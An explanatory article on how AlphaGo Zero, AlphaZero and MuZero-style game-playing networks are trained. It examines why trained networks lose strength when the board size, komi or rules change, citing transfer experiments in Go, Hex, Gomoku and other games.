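# The brittleness of AlphaGo-style game-playing systems when the board size or the rules change

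## How AlphaGo-style programs learn to play

The London company DeepMind built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Specialists in computer games had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020). DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, and other developers have written programs with the same basic design. In these programs, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, which guides a search through possible continuations. The network improves mostly or wholly through self-play, which means training on games the program plays against itself.

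The resulting programs are far stronger than any human at the game they trained on, but many play badly, or cannot play at all, when the board size or a rule changes. The usual word for this is brittleness, meaning a large loss of playing strength after a change that leaves most of the game the same. Some networks do carry over to larger boards, and KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays many board sizes and rule sets with one network because its training covered them. Whether a change weakens a program depends on which parts of the game training fixes inside the network and which parts stay outside it.

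### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black moves first, and stones stay in place unless captured. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures its stones and removes them from the board. The rules also forbid moves that recreate an earlier position, because otherwise two players could capture and recapture the same stone forever.

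A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first. Usually, such a group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill the first because a stone placed there would have no liberties, while the group would still have a liberty in the other eye. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group, or capture the stones around it. In games between people, the players normally agree at the end to remove dead stones without playing out the capture.

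The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, which the Chinese rules use, each player counts their own stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White then adds komi, which are points that offset Black's advantage in moving first. With a komi of 7.5, Black needs at least 185 of the 361 points to win instead of 181, and the half point prevents a draw. If one player is weaker, they take Black and start with handicap stones, commonly two to nine, already on the board. People also play on 13 by 13 and 9 by 9 boards, so club players are used to changes in size, komi and handicap.

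### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so it plays its first games randomly. It then repeatedly plays against itself with the help of the search and trains the network on the results of the search and the games.

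The cycle begins by encoding the position as a stack of 17 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, which is the network's input. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and at the seven previous time steps, and eight do the same for the opponent. The last grid holds all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The input includes past positions because Go bans repetition, which makes the legality of a move depend on earlier positions. It includes the colour to move because komi favours White and is not shown on the board. The input does not include the size of komi, so a change in komi leaves it the same.

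The network computes two outputs from the encoded position s, written (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives a probability for each possible move, including a pass. The value v is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move.

Next comes the tree search, here Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising continuations instead of working through all of them. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down a growing tree of continuations. At every position on the way it picks the move with the highest total of

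Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- P is the probability that the policy gives to the move.
- n is the number of earlier simulations that chose this move from this position.
- N is the number of visits to all moves from this position together.
- Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through this move, and it starts at 0.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

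When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy output sets P for the moves from that position, and the search averages the value output into Q for every move on the path to it. If the game is over at that position, the search uses the true result instead of the network's value.

For example, in a position with N = 100 and c = 1, a move with P = 0.5, n = 80 and Q = 0.10 has a total of about 0.16. Another move with P = 0.1, n = 4 and Q = 0.05 has a total of 0.25, so the next simulation goes there, although its average so far is lower. An untried move to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001 has a total of 0.01, which would rise only to 0.04 at N = 1,600. As long as some other move stays above that, the search never tries it. The search can therefore correct the policy on the moves it examines, but the policy largely determines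 which moves those are, so the search may miss a good move that the policy has almost ruled out.

Search greatly improves the network's play in the game it was trained on. Silver and colleagues compared the finished AlphaGo Zero with its network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning three games in four, the network alone rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185.

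After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities π, with each move's share proportional to its visit count n raised to the power 1/τ. The temperature τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game, so the program samples moves in proportion to their visits. After that, τ is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into P at the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move has some chance of being tried. The sampling and the noise widen the range of positions the network trains on, but every position still comes from a 19×19 game in which the program plays both sides.

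A game ends when both sides pass, when one side's prospects fall below a threshold for resignation, or after 722 moves. The program scores it and records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every position in the game it stores s, π and z, with z taken from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

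l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network gave v = 0.6 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. The sum runs over all moves a and, for given search probabilities π, is smallest when the policy p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squared weights θ, multiplied by a small constant λ. It keeps the weights from growing large, which helps prevent overfitting.

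So the network learns to produce directly what the search produced with 1,600 simulations. The next round of search starts from that better policy and value and yields better targets. AlphaGo Zero used new weights to play training games only after they had won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the previous best. After 4.9 million training games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

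Silver and colleagues also found that the program learned standard corner sequences that human professionals play, the life and death of groups, and endgame play, but learned ladders much later. A ladder is a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn it in their first lessons. The delay may arise because the network is built from small local filters, each covering 3 by 3 points. Whether a small group lives depends mostly on the stones around it, while a ladder can depend on a single stone at the far side of the board. This explanation is conjecture, since Silver and colleagues found the delay surprising and gave no cause.

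### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind trained the 2016 version of AlphaGo's policy network first to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning, using the outcomes of its own games (Silver, 2016). A separate value network evaluated positions, and the search also used rollouts, in which a simpler, faster policy played the game to the end.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollouts and the handcrafted input features, and merged the two networks into one. To see what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on them. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network, but it was a weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training.

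*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, needed few changes. Because Go is symmetric, AlphaGo Zero could train on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. AlphaZero does not do this, because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board. Its value predicts the expected result, with 0 for a draw. It also updates a single network continually, without AlphaGo Zero's 400-game matches.

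*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the final version of the work, reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against the chess program Stockfish. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero used the same network architecture and nearly the same settings for all three games.

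DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights every time. The training method proved general, but the trained chess player never had to play shogi or Go. It could not have accepted a Go position as input, because its network takes a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8, while the Go network takes 17 grids of 19 by 19. The AlphaZero paper closes with the ambition of a system "that can learn to master any game". Its results are strong evidence that one procedure can produce a superhuman player for each of several games by training on that game, but they include no test of how any of those players would fare in a game that differed from its own.

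DeepMind's MuZero replaces the simulator that AlphaZero uses during lookahead with a learned model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One part of the network turns the observed position into a list of internal numbers, the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a move and computes the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. A third computes policy and value from a hidden state. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but it steps from one hidden state to the next without using the rules about what a move does or whether the game has ended. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

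| Program | Human games in training | Games | Rules inside the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Go | Supplied by the programmers |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Go | Supplied by the programmers |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | Go, chess and shogi, with a separate instance for each | Supplied by the programmers |
| MuZero (2019) | No | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games | Replaced by a learned model |

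### Where the rules of the game enter

AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, although it is described as learning "without human knowledge". Silver and colleagues list what someone would have to replace before it could learn a different game: the simulator of the rules, the scoring, the 19×19 input and the use of symmetry. In both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the rules enter through the input encoding, the search and the training targets, and a rule change affects each of these differently.

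The input encoding contains the facts that the designers thought a player of the game would need. For chess, Silver and colleagues added grids for castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress, because these can determine which moves are legal or whether the game is drawn. For shogi, they added counts of captured pieces, which a player may put back on the board. If a new rule makes some other fact important, the encoding lacks that fact until someone redesigns the input, and the network then needs at least some further training.

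The search uses rules written as ordinary program code. A move generator lists the legal moves and produces the position that follows each one, and a scoring routine determines the result of finished games. A programmer can rewrite this code for a new rule without retraining the network. AlphaZero's search would then immediately consider only legal moves and score finished games correctly. However, most simulations stop well before the end of the game, where the search depends on the network's estimate of the outcome.

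MuZero has less of this protection. Its program still obtains the legal moves for the position on the board, and the real game still supplies the results, but everything further down the tree comes from the learned model. After a rule change, that model would go on simulating the old game until it had trained further. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that they could drop the check for legal moves inside the tree because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. This becomes a handicap if a new rule permits such a move, because the move's P starts close to zero and the selection formula will give it few simulations or none.

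The rules affect the network's weights through the training targets. Every z comes from scoring a finished game, and every π comes from a search that used the rules. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a mechanical form of area scoring that counts every stone still on the board as alive, so the program had to capture dead stones to get credit for them. DeepMind chose this method because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the boundaries are settled. The evaluation matches, however, used Chinese rules. AlphaGo Zero won them by wide margins despite this slight difference, probably because the two methods agree whenever no dead stones remain at the end.

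A change in komi is harder to handle. Lowering komi from 7.5 to 0.5 means editing one number in the scoring routine, but a network of this kind trained at 7.5 has no equivalent number to edit. It learned its value estimates from the results of millions of games at 7.5, so it will keep rating close positions as if White still had the other seven points.

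## What counts as transfer and what counts as brittleness

If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero at a komi of 0.5 from the start, it would probably have become as strong at that komi as it did at 7.5. A change in komi is therefore a problem for the trained network, not for the training method. People use the name AlphaZero for both the method and the trained programs, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about one for a fact about the other.

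### The method and the player

As a method, AlphaZero is very general. Apart from the encoding of positions and moves, Silver and colleagues adjusted only the exploration noise for each game, scaling it to the typical number of legal moves.

Transfer and brittleness are properties of a trained network, not of the training method, which is much more general. The shogi network outputs probabilities for 11,259 moves, such as sliding a piece three squares forward or dropping a captured piece back onto the board. The Go network outputs 362, one for each point and one for a pass. None of the shogi outputs represents placing a stone on a 19×19 board, so the shogi network cannot play Go until someone replaces its input and output layers. The new layers would start with random weights, so the network would still play badly without more training.

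### Measuring transfer

In machine learning, transfer means that experience of one task helps a program with another. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, measured it for networks trained in the style of AlphaZero. They trained one network for each of several variants of nine board games, for 20 hours on 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. They then had networks trained on one variant (the source game) play another variant of the same game (the target game) against a specialist, a network trained only on the target game. Both sides used 800 search iterations per move.

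Their setup turns the main terms into quantities:

- Zero-shot transfer means that the source network plays the target game with no further training. The measure is its score against the specialist over 300 games.
- Fine-tuning means that the source network trains for another 20 hours, now on the target game. The measure is again its score against the specialist.
- Training from scratch means starting from random weights, as the specialist did.
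- Negative transfer means that the network scores below 50% after fine-tuning, so random weights would have been a better starting point.

A zero-shot score well below 50% can still show some transfer, because the source network has never trained on the target game. A later summary, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024), suggests that anything substantially above 0% is arguably a degree of success. After fine-tuning, both networks have trained on the target game for 20 hours, so 50% becomes the natural dividing line between positive and negative transfer. However, a match of 300 games between equal players has a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points, so a score of 46% is weak evidence of negative transfer. Luck in training adds more uncertainty, because each variant had only one network.

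The fine-tuned network has also trained for 40 hours in total, twice as long as the specialist. Whether this is fair depends on what the comparison is meant to test. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, distinguish between counting only the time spent on the target task and counting all the training time. Counting only the target task makes sense if the source network already exists. If someone trains on an easier game purely as a step towards a harder one, it makes sense to count all the training time, and the fair opponent would be a specialist with 40 hours of training. The scores from Soemers and colleagues therefore show whether an existing network is worth reusing, but not whether the two-step route takes less training overall.

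Taylor and Stone also list "jumpstart" and "time to threshold". Jumpstart is the transferred network's advantage over an untrained one before either trains on the target task. A network could have a large jumpstart and still lose every game to the specialist. Time to threshold is the training time needed to reach a chosen level of performance. It is useful for budgeting, but the result depends on the level chosen.

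Even zero-shot transfer can involve some human work. Soemers and colleagues wrote general rules for matching the network's inputs and outputs between two games by meaning, for example by pairing the grids that mark each player's pieces. For zero-shot tests, they zeroed the weights for any input that had no counterpart. The search used the target game's rules, so a zero-shot score measures the old network combined with an up-to-date search, which may hide some of the network's mistakes.

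### Choosing the yardstick

Suppose that a transferred network scores 30% against a specialist. On the Elo scale, a player with an expected score p has a rating advantage of

D = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.3, this is 400 · log₁₀(0.3/0.7), or about −147 points. If the specialist is 1,000 points stronger than the best human, the transferred network is still 853 points stronger than that person and should win more than 99% of their games. The same result can then accurately be described as losing seven games in ten to the specialist after a small change to the game, or as superhuman play at a game the network has never trained on.

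The same 30% would be much less impressive against a weak specialist. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips just to generate AlphaZero's training games, so the specialists of Soemers and colleagues, with their 8 GPUs, were probably much further from the best possible play. Transfer can also look better than it is because networks for large boards get through less training in 20 hours, which may be part of why some networks from smaller boards beat them.

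A score of 0% is harder to interpret, because the formula gives no finite value at p = 0. If a network loses all 300 games, its true expected score is probably below 1%, which puts it at least 800 points behind. But the gap could also be 3,000 points, and only matches against weaker opponents can show how large it is and whether the network is playing sensibly or almost at random.

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) tests an AlphaZero-style program on a 7×7 grid with one blocked square, where a player wins by getting four in a row. The first player can always win with perfect play, wherever the block is, so any loss when playing first must come from a mistake. Tan and Motani trained the program with the block in the centre, then moved the block one square diagonally. Playing first against Minimax, a conventional search program with a handwritten evaluation, the trained program went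 from winning 100–0 to losing 0–100. It still beat a player that chose random moves 100–0, so it had kept some of its playing ability.

That position of the block was also an unusually bad case. Across all 49 positions, the program won 139 of 490 games as first player with 100 search simulations per move, and 364 with 1,000 simulations. Scores like 0–100 also need to be read with care because one version of the program used no search and always played the move its network rated highest. If Minimax was equally predictable, their 100 games were probably the same game 100 times.

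Transfer can also be judged by comparison with human players. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines a network that learned chess by imitating recorded play rather than by self-play. One test was Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The network adapted its strategy only partly, and the paper contrasts this with programs that search explicitly. But against players on the chess website Lichess, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at standard chess. My guess is that shuffling the pieces also makes people's memorised openings useless, so both sides get worse.

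Taylor and Stone warn that comparisons with people are easy to manipulate. If people are already good at the target task, earlier practice on another task will barely help them. A program that starts out very bad at the target task can then appear to transfer better than people, even though it is still far worse at the task.

Another natural comparison is between a network's strength on the changed game and its strength on the old one. This requires a common scale, since ratings in different games are hard to compare. One solution is to use the same outside opponent throughout. *GameSmith* (2026), a study of language models trained by self-play, did this on 54 unfamiliar variants, each of which changed the encoding, a rule or the size of a game. Models from one of its two training pipelines won more often, but they were already ahead before any self-play, so self-play preserved their lead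 and did not create it. The drawback of a fixed opponent is that it may also get weaker or stronger when the game changes.

Brittleness is usually best measured against a specialist, a network trained for the same amount of time on the game being tested. On its old game, the source network is itself the specialist, so its expected score is 50%. If it scores 30% against the specialist on the new game, it has lost 147 Elo points. There is no agreed threshold at which such a loss counts as brittleness, so it is better to give the number and the opponent than the label alone.

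### Failures that resemble brittleness

If a network cannot accept the new position as input, we cannot measure its playing strength in the new game. This limitation comes from the architecture and would remain even if the network had learned principles that applied perfectly to that game.

Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, means doing well on the training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind. For a Go network, the new examples would be positions from new games under the same rules, so testing for overfitting doesn't require changing the game. Tan and Motani suspect that their program overfitted, but it won every game against Minimax with the block in the centre. The term fits better if each location of the block counts as one example. By that count, the program trained on a single example, so it is not surprising that it failed to learn what a block does in general.

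A strong program can also lose when the game hasn't changed, if its opponent searches for positions that the program's network misjudges. These positions may be very rare in normal play. The specialists in transfer experiments don't search for them, since they have trained only against themselves. Losing to a specialist therefore suggests a broader weakness at the new game.

### Four test cases

Go on a 20×20 board is the simplest case. AlphaZero's Go network has 362 outputs, but the larger board needs 401, so the network cannot play on it. Calling this brittleness would be misleading, because the network's format does not fit the game. A fully convolutional network, which applies the same local operations at every point, can run on the larger board, so whether it is brittle depends on how well it plays there.

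When only the komi changes, by contrast, the network still accepts every position and evaluates it exactly as before, because its input leaves out komi. Suppose Black finishes with 183 points on the board and White with 178. White wins by 2.5 points at a komi of 7.5, but Black wins by 4.5 at a komi of 0.5. Near the end of such a game, the old network could take unnecessary risks as Black, because it would evaluate a winning position as losing, and play too safely as White. In lopsided positions, the error would matter much less. To judge whether the total loss is large enough to call the network brittle, we need test games in which it plays each colour equally often. Even a perfect player would win less often as White after the komi fell, because White's task would be harder.

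If the left edge of the board joined the right edge, and the top joined the bottom, there would still be 361 points, so the network's input and output would fit. Silver and colleagues note that Go suits convolutional networks partly because its rules depend on which points are adjacent, and the rules would still depend on this. But such networks typically treat everything beyond the edge as zeros, so a group that crossed the join would look like two separate groups, and the network would miss some of its liberties. A programmer could make the filters wrap around without changing any weights. This would still be zero-shot transfer, but it would now test whether the network's knowledge applies to a board without edges.

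Much of the network's knowledge of Go would not apply on a board without corners, where the standard corner sequences could not be played. Much of what human experts know would not apply either. It is debatable whether this change "leaves most of the game the same", because the written rules would barely change but good strategy would change a lot. A heavy defeat by a specialist would show that the network transferred poorly, but it would be weaker evidence of brittleness than a similar defeat after a small change in komi.

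Reversing the winning condition of Hex raises the same problem in a more extreme form. In Hex, two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. In the reversed game, whoever connects their sides loses. The board, the input and the legal moves stay the same, but a network trained on one version has learned to pursue the result that loses in the other. On an 11×11 board, Soemers and colleagues found zero-shot scores of 0% for transfer in both directions between the two games. This is a complete failure of zero-shot transfer, but I hesitate to call it brittleness, because the change reverses the goal of the game.

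Fine-tuning gave very different results in the two directions. The network from standard Hex reached 98.33% against the specialist in the reversed game, so its weights were a good starting point even though its play had been useless before fine-tuning. The network from the reversed game reached only 45.33% in standard Hex, which is within the margin of error of 50% for a 300-game match. When Soemers and colleagues reset the final layers before fine-tuning, it scored 41%, which is better evidence of mild negative transfer. Negative transfer was much clearer in a network trained on standard 19×19 Hex, which scored 3.33% after fine-tuning on the reversed 11×11 game.

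## Changing the size or shape of the board

AlphaGo Zero's network cannot accept a 9×9 board because of a small part near its outputs. Networks designed without that part can play on a new board, where their scores against specialists range from 0% to 100%. Some of that spread reflects differences in how much training the networks had rather than how well they transferred.

### Why some networks cannot accept another board

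Most of AlphaGo Zero's network consists of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point of the board. Each layer has 256 filters, and each filter combines a 3×3 area from all 256 planes (grids with one number per point) that the previous layer produced. Each layer therefore has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 filter weights, whatever the size of the board.

The policy output is different. A last convolution reduces the 256 planes to 2, which leaves 2 × 361 = 722 numbers on a 19×19 board. A fully connected layer then links each of these numbers to each of the 362 moves, and every link has its own weight:

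722 × 362 = 261,364

On a 9×9 board there would be 2 × 81 = 162 numbers and 82 moves, so the layer would need

162 × 82 = 13,284

Nothing determines which of the 261,364 weights should fill the 13,284 places in the 9×9 board's layer. Each weight belongs to one particular point and one particular move, such as the influence of the centre point on a move in the top left corner. A programmer could keep only the weights inside a 9×9 window of the large board, but no such window has edges on all four sides, as the small board does. A window in the corner has edges on two sides, and one in the centre has none. For a 20×20 board, the layer would need 320,800 weights, about 59,000 more than exist.

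The value output has a similar layer, which links 361 numbers to 256 units with 92,416 weights. These two fully connected layers hold only about 1.6% of the weights in the smaller of the two AlphaGo Zero networks, which has 39 convolutional layers before the outputs. The rest of the network could run on a board of any size.

Accounts differ on whether the policy network in the original 2016 AlphaGo had fully connected layers. Soemers and colleagues describe both the policy network and the value network as convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, but Silver's methods section describes only the value network that way. The policy network ended with a single 1×1 filter, which produces one number per point, and added a separate constant to each number. To run it on a 9×9 board, a programmer would have had to replace the 361 constants with 81 new ones but could have kept every other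 weight.

*A0 policy head ambiguity*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, quotes the published description of AlphaZero, in which the policy ends in a convolution for chess and shogi but in a fully connected layer for Go. The value output has a fully connected layer in all three games, so it would not run on a 10×10 chessboard. The chess policy could produce numbers for that board, but its encoding has no output for a slide of more than seven squares, the longest possible on a normal chessboard.

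One way round the problem is to present the small board to the unchanged network as a large one. This works exactly in Hex, because a small Hex board is the same as a larger one with extra stones already in place along the borders, as Gao, Yan and colleagues pointed out in *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex* (2018). Go has no equivalent, because its edges belong to neither player. A wall of black stones would give Black's groups something to connect to, and a margin of empty points would give both sides liberties that they shouldn't have. The method also works only for boards smaller than the one the network was built for.

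### Designs that accept any board

A fully convolutional network leaves out the fully connected layers that depend on the board's size. Its policy comes from a final convolution, which gives each point its own score. The value has to be a single number, so the network first applies global pooling: it takes, for example, the average of each plane over the whole board. Twenty planes then give twenty averages on any board, and a small ordinary layer turns these into the value. The Gomoku networks of Soemers and colleagues each had 180,472 weights, whether the board was 9×9 or 19×19. (In Gomoku, players take turns placing stones and the first to get five in a row wins.)

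Most of Gao and colleagues' Hex network works on any board size. Its three outputs are the policy, an estimate of the value of each possible move, and an estimate of the value of the position. Only the position estimate depends on the board size, because it uses a fully connected layer with one weight per cell. On a board of a different size, they switch that output off and the search uses the move values instead.

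Graph networks drop the grid altogether. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Train on Small, Play the Large*, built a program called ScalableAlphaZero, which treats every point as a node with links to its horizontal and vertical neighbours. Each node holds a list of numbers h, and in each round the network updates it to

h′ = F((1 + ε) · h + sum of the neighbours' h)

where F is a small neural network, the same for all nodes, and ε is a constant. A larger board only adds nodes. The network runs three such rounds, so information could normally travel just three steps. To get around this, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv added a dummy node with a link to every point. Information can now cross the board in two rounds, but only as part of a sum over all the points.

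ScalableAlphaZero also evaluates random parts of the board during the search and uses the results to adjust the policy. On a 16×16 board, it samples eight parts, each containing 169 to 225 of the 256 points.

A third option is the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2025) uses one in an AlphaZero-style program. The network turns the area around each point into a list of numbers called a token, and in every layer each token can draw on all the others, however far apart they are. An extra token collects the information for the value. Because the tokens alone don't show their positions on the board, the network adds a learned code for each position and stretches or shrinks these codes to fit the board. The code for a corner therefore stays in the corner, but the code for the third line of a 6×6 board ends up near the fourth line of a 9×9 board. This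 shift may matter in games that depend on the exact distance from the edge.

Flexibility does not have to make a network weaker. When Soemers and colleagues trained many architectures for 24 hours each, the fully convolutional ones with global pooling were generally among the strongest. Gao and colleagues' flexible network made slightly larger prediction errors than a similar network built only for 13×13. Fujita's transformer lost the most strength. Its basic version was up to about 270 Elo points weaker than AlphaZero on the boards the transformer had trained on, even though it had 11.2 million weights to AlphaZero's 7.1 million.

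### Why accepting a board is not enough

A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters moves information by one point, so the number of layers limits how far apart two stones can be and still affect the same output. AlphaGo's 2016 policy network had one layer with 5×5 filters followed by eleven with 3×3 filters, giving it a reach of 2 + 11 = 13 points, less than the width of the board. Hand-written code partly made up for this by working out ladders and supplying the result as an input. AlphaGo Zero's 39 layers reach 39 points, more than enough for 19×19. But training on a 9×9 board never requires a network to carry information further than eight points, so its weights may not do so on a larger board even if it has enough layers.

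Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv tested how much playing strength a program loses when it uses only local information. One of their players applied a small convolutional network to every small patch of the large board and combined the results. Against an AlphaZero-style program trained on the full board, it scored 10% in 16×16 Othello, while the complete ScalableAlphaZero scored 54%. In 17×17 Gomoku, the patch player scored 74%. The difference makes sense because a winning line in Gomoku is only five stones long, whereas a single move in Othello can flip discs along a whole row.

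A larger board also has a smaller share of its points near an edge. The centre of a 9×9 board is on the fifth line from every side, but 81 of the 361 points on a 19×19 board are further from the edge than that. A network trained on the small board has never evaluated a stone that far from an edge, and its training did not penalise it for relying on an edge being nearby.

Quantities that add up over the board cause a different problem, most clearly in Go. Suppose the value output depends on an average over all points, where a point counts +1 if Black will own it and −1 if White will. With a komi of 7.5, Black wins if this average is above 7.5/361, or about 0.021, on a 19×19 board, and above 7.5/81, or about 0.093, on a 9×9 board. An average of 0.05 therefore means that Black wins by about 10 points on the large board and loses by about 3 on the small one. A network that pools only averages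 and has trained on only one size gets no training signal to adjust the threshold for other sizes. KataGo's network also pools averages scaled by the size of the board. Othello avoids the problem because the player with more discs wins, so the threshold is zero on every board. None of the nine games that Soemers and colleagues tested is decided by counting points, so their results may be too optimistic for Go.

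A larger board also causes a problem for the policy, which converts the scores of all the moves into probabilities that add up to 1. Every extra point takes a share of the total. If one move has a score of 6 and all the others have 0, its probability is e⁶/(e⁶ + 80), or 83%, among 81 moves, but only 53% among 361. The search therefore starts with a weaker recommendation. It also has fewer simulations per point, about ten on a 9×9 board and two on a 19×19 board if the total is 800.

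Finally, games on larger boards last longer. A player that makes a decisive mistake on 1% of its moves has a 74% chance of getting through 30 moves without one, but only a 30% chance of getting through 120. A player slightly weaker than the specialist can therefore lose many more games on a large board than on a small one.

### Moving between board sizes

Soemers and colleagues made the most extensive measurements by running matches between their networks. Seven of their nine games had boards of the same shape in several sizes, giving 54 pairings in which a network moved to a larger board and 54 in which it moved to a smaller one.

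With no further training, networks moved to a larger board beat the specialist for that board in 25 of the 54 pairings, and in 11 of those 25 they won every game. Networks moved to a smaller board never scored above 50%, though they often won a fair share of games. The results for Hex show this pattern most clearly. Each row is a network, each column is the board it played on, and each number is the network's percentage score against that board's specialist.

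| Trained on | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 19×19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7 | – | 38 | 15 | 77 | 92 |
| 9×9 | 22 | – | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 11×11 | 20 | 30 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 13×13 | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Transfer appeared to work well from small boards to large ones and badly in the other direction, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of direction from the effect of the amount of training. Networks for small boards completed more training in their 20 hours because the network and the code for the rules both run faster on a small board, and the games are shorter. Soemers and colleagues plotted each score against the ratio of training epochs between the source network and the specialist (an epoch was 256 batches of 128 positions). In every move to a larger board, the source network had completed at least as many epochs as the specialist,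 and in every move to a smaller board, no more than the specialist.

The network trained on 11×11 Hex won every game against the network trained on 13×13 Hex, on both board sizes. The simplest explanation is that the 13×13 network had barely learned the game. Some of the other networks trained on large boards were probably just as weak. The one for full 9×9 shogi lost slightly more than half its games to a network trained on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game with one type of piece.

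Because each pair of networks met on both boards, we can still extract something about the cost of changing size. Let s be network A's general advantage over network B in Elo points, u the cost to A of moving to B's board, and d the cost to B of moving to A's board. If these simply add up, which is only roughly true, A's lead on B's board and B's lead on A's board are

D₁ = s − u

D₂ = −s − d

The sum is −(u + d), so s cancels out, and half of u + d is the average drop in performance from the change in size. The difference between u and d can't be separated from s, so we can't tell from these matches which direction is harder.

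In Gomoku, the 9×9 network scored 18.67% against the 19×19 network on the 19×19 board, and the 19×19 network scored 19.83% against the 9×9 network on the 9×9 board. Playing on the other network's board size therefore lowered strength by an average of about 250 Elo points. The average loss is about 160 points between 9×9 and 15×15, and about 100 between 9×9 and 13×13. Among the 13×13, 15×15 and 19×19 boards, it is below 30 points for every pair, which is within the margin of error. In Hex, the average loss is about 270 points between 7×7 and 11×11, but only 50 between 9×9 and 11×11. In these two games, changing the board size weakens a network mostly when one of the boards is very small.

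Breakthrough, a game in which each side's two rows of pawns race to reach the opposite edge, is an exception to this pattern. The 6×6 network lost all 300 games on the 8×8 board, and the 8×8 network scored only 10% on the 6×6 board. This may be because the outcome of a race depends on the exact number of steps to the far side, which changes with board size.

After fine-tuning, 51 of the 54 networks transferred to a larger board scored above 50%. The 6×6 Breakthrough network, which had lost every game on the 8×8 board, now scored 87.33% there, and the 9×9 Gomoku network rose from 18.67% to 78% on the 19×19 board. A poor zero-shot score is therefore a poor guide to whether the weights are worth keeping. The serious failures were all in transfers to a smaller board. A network for 19×19 Diagonal Hex, a version of Hex in which only diagonal connections count, still lost every game on the 11×11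 board, and the 12×12 network for the Hawaiian jumping game Konane scored 20.67% on the 8×8 board. The fine-tuned networks had extra training, which makes their successes less impressive and their failures harder to excuse.

### Comparisons with more balanced training

Gao and colleagues trained their Hex network on recorded games instead of self-play. The network learned to imitate MoHex 2.0, an older search program that evaluates positions by playing them out with handcrafted and learned patterns. They trained one version on 9×9 games and another on 13×13 games, each for 100 passes through the data. They then combined each network with MoHex's search, at 10,000 simulations per move, and played each combination against the original program. The numbers are percentages of games won.

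| Network | 9×9 | 10×10 | 11×11 | 12×12 | 13×13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 13×13 | 67.9 | 72.5 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| Trained on 9×9 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 65.7 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
| Trained on 9×9, policy only | 68.5 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |

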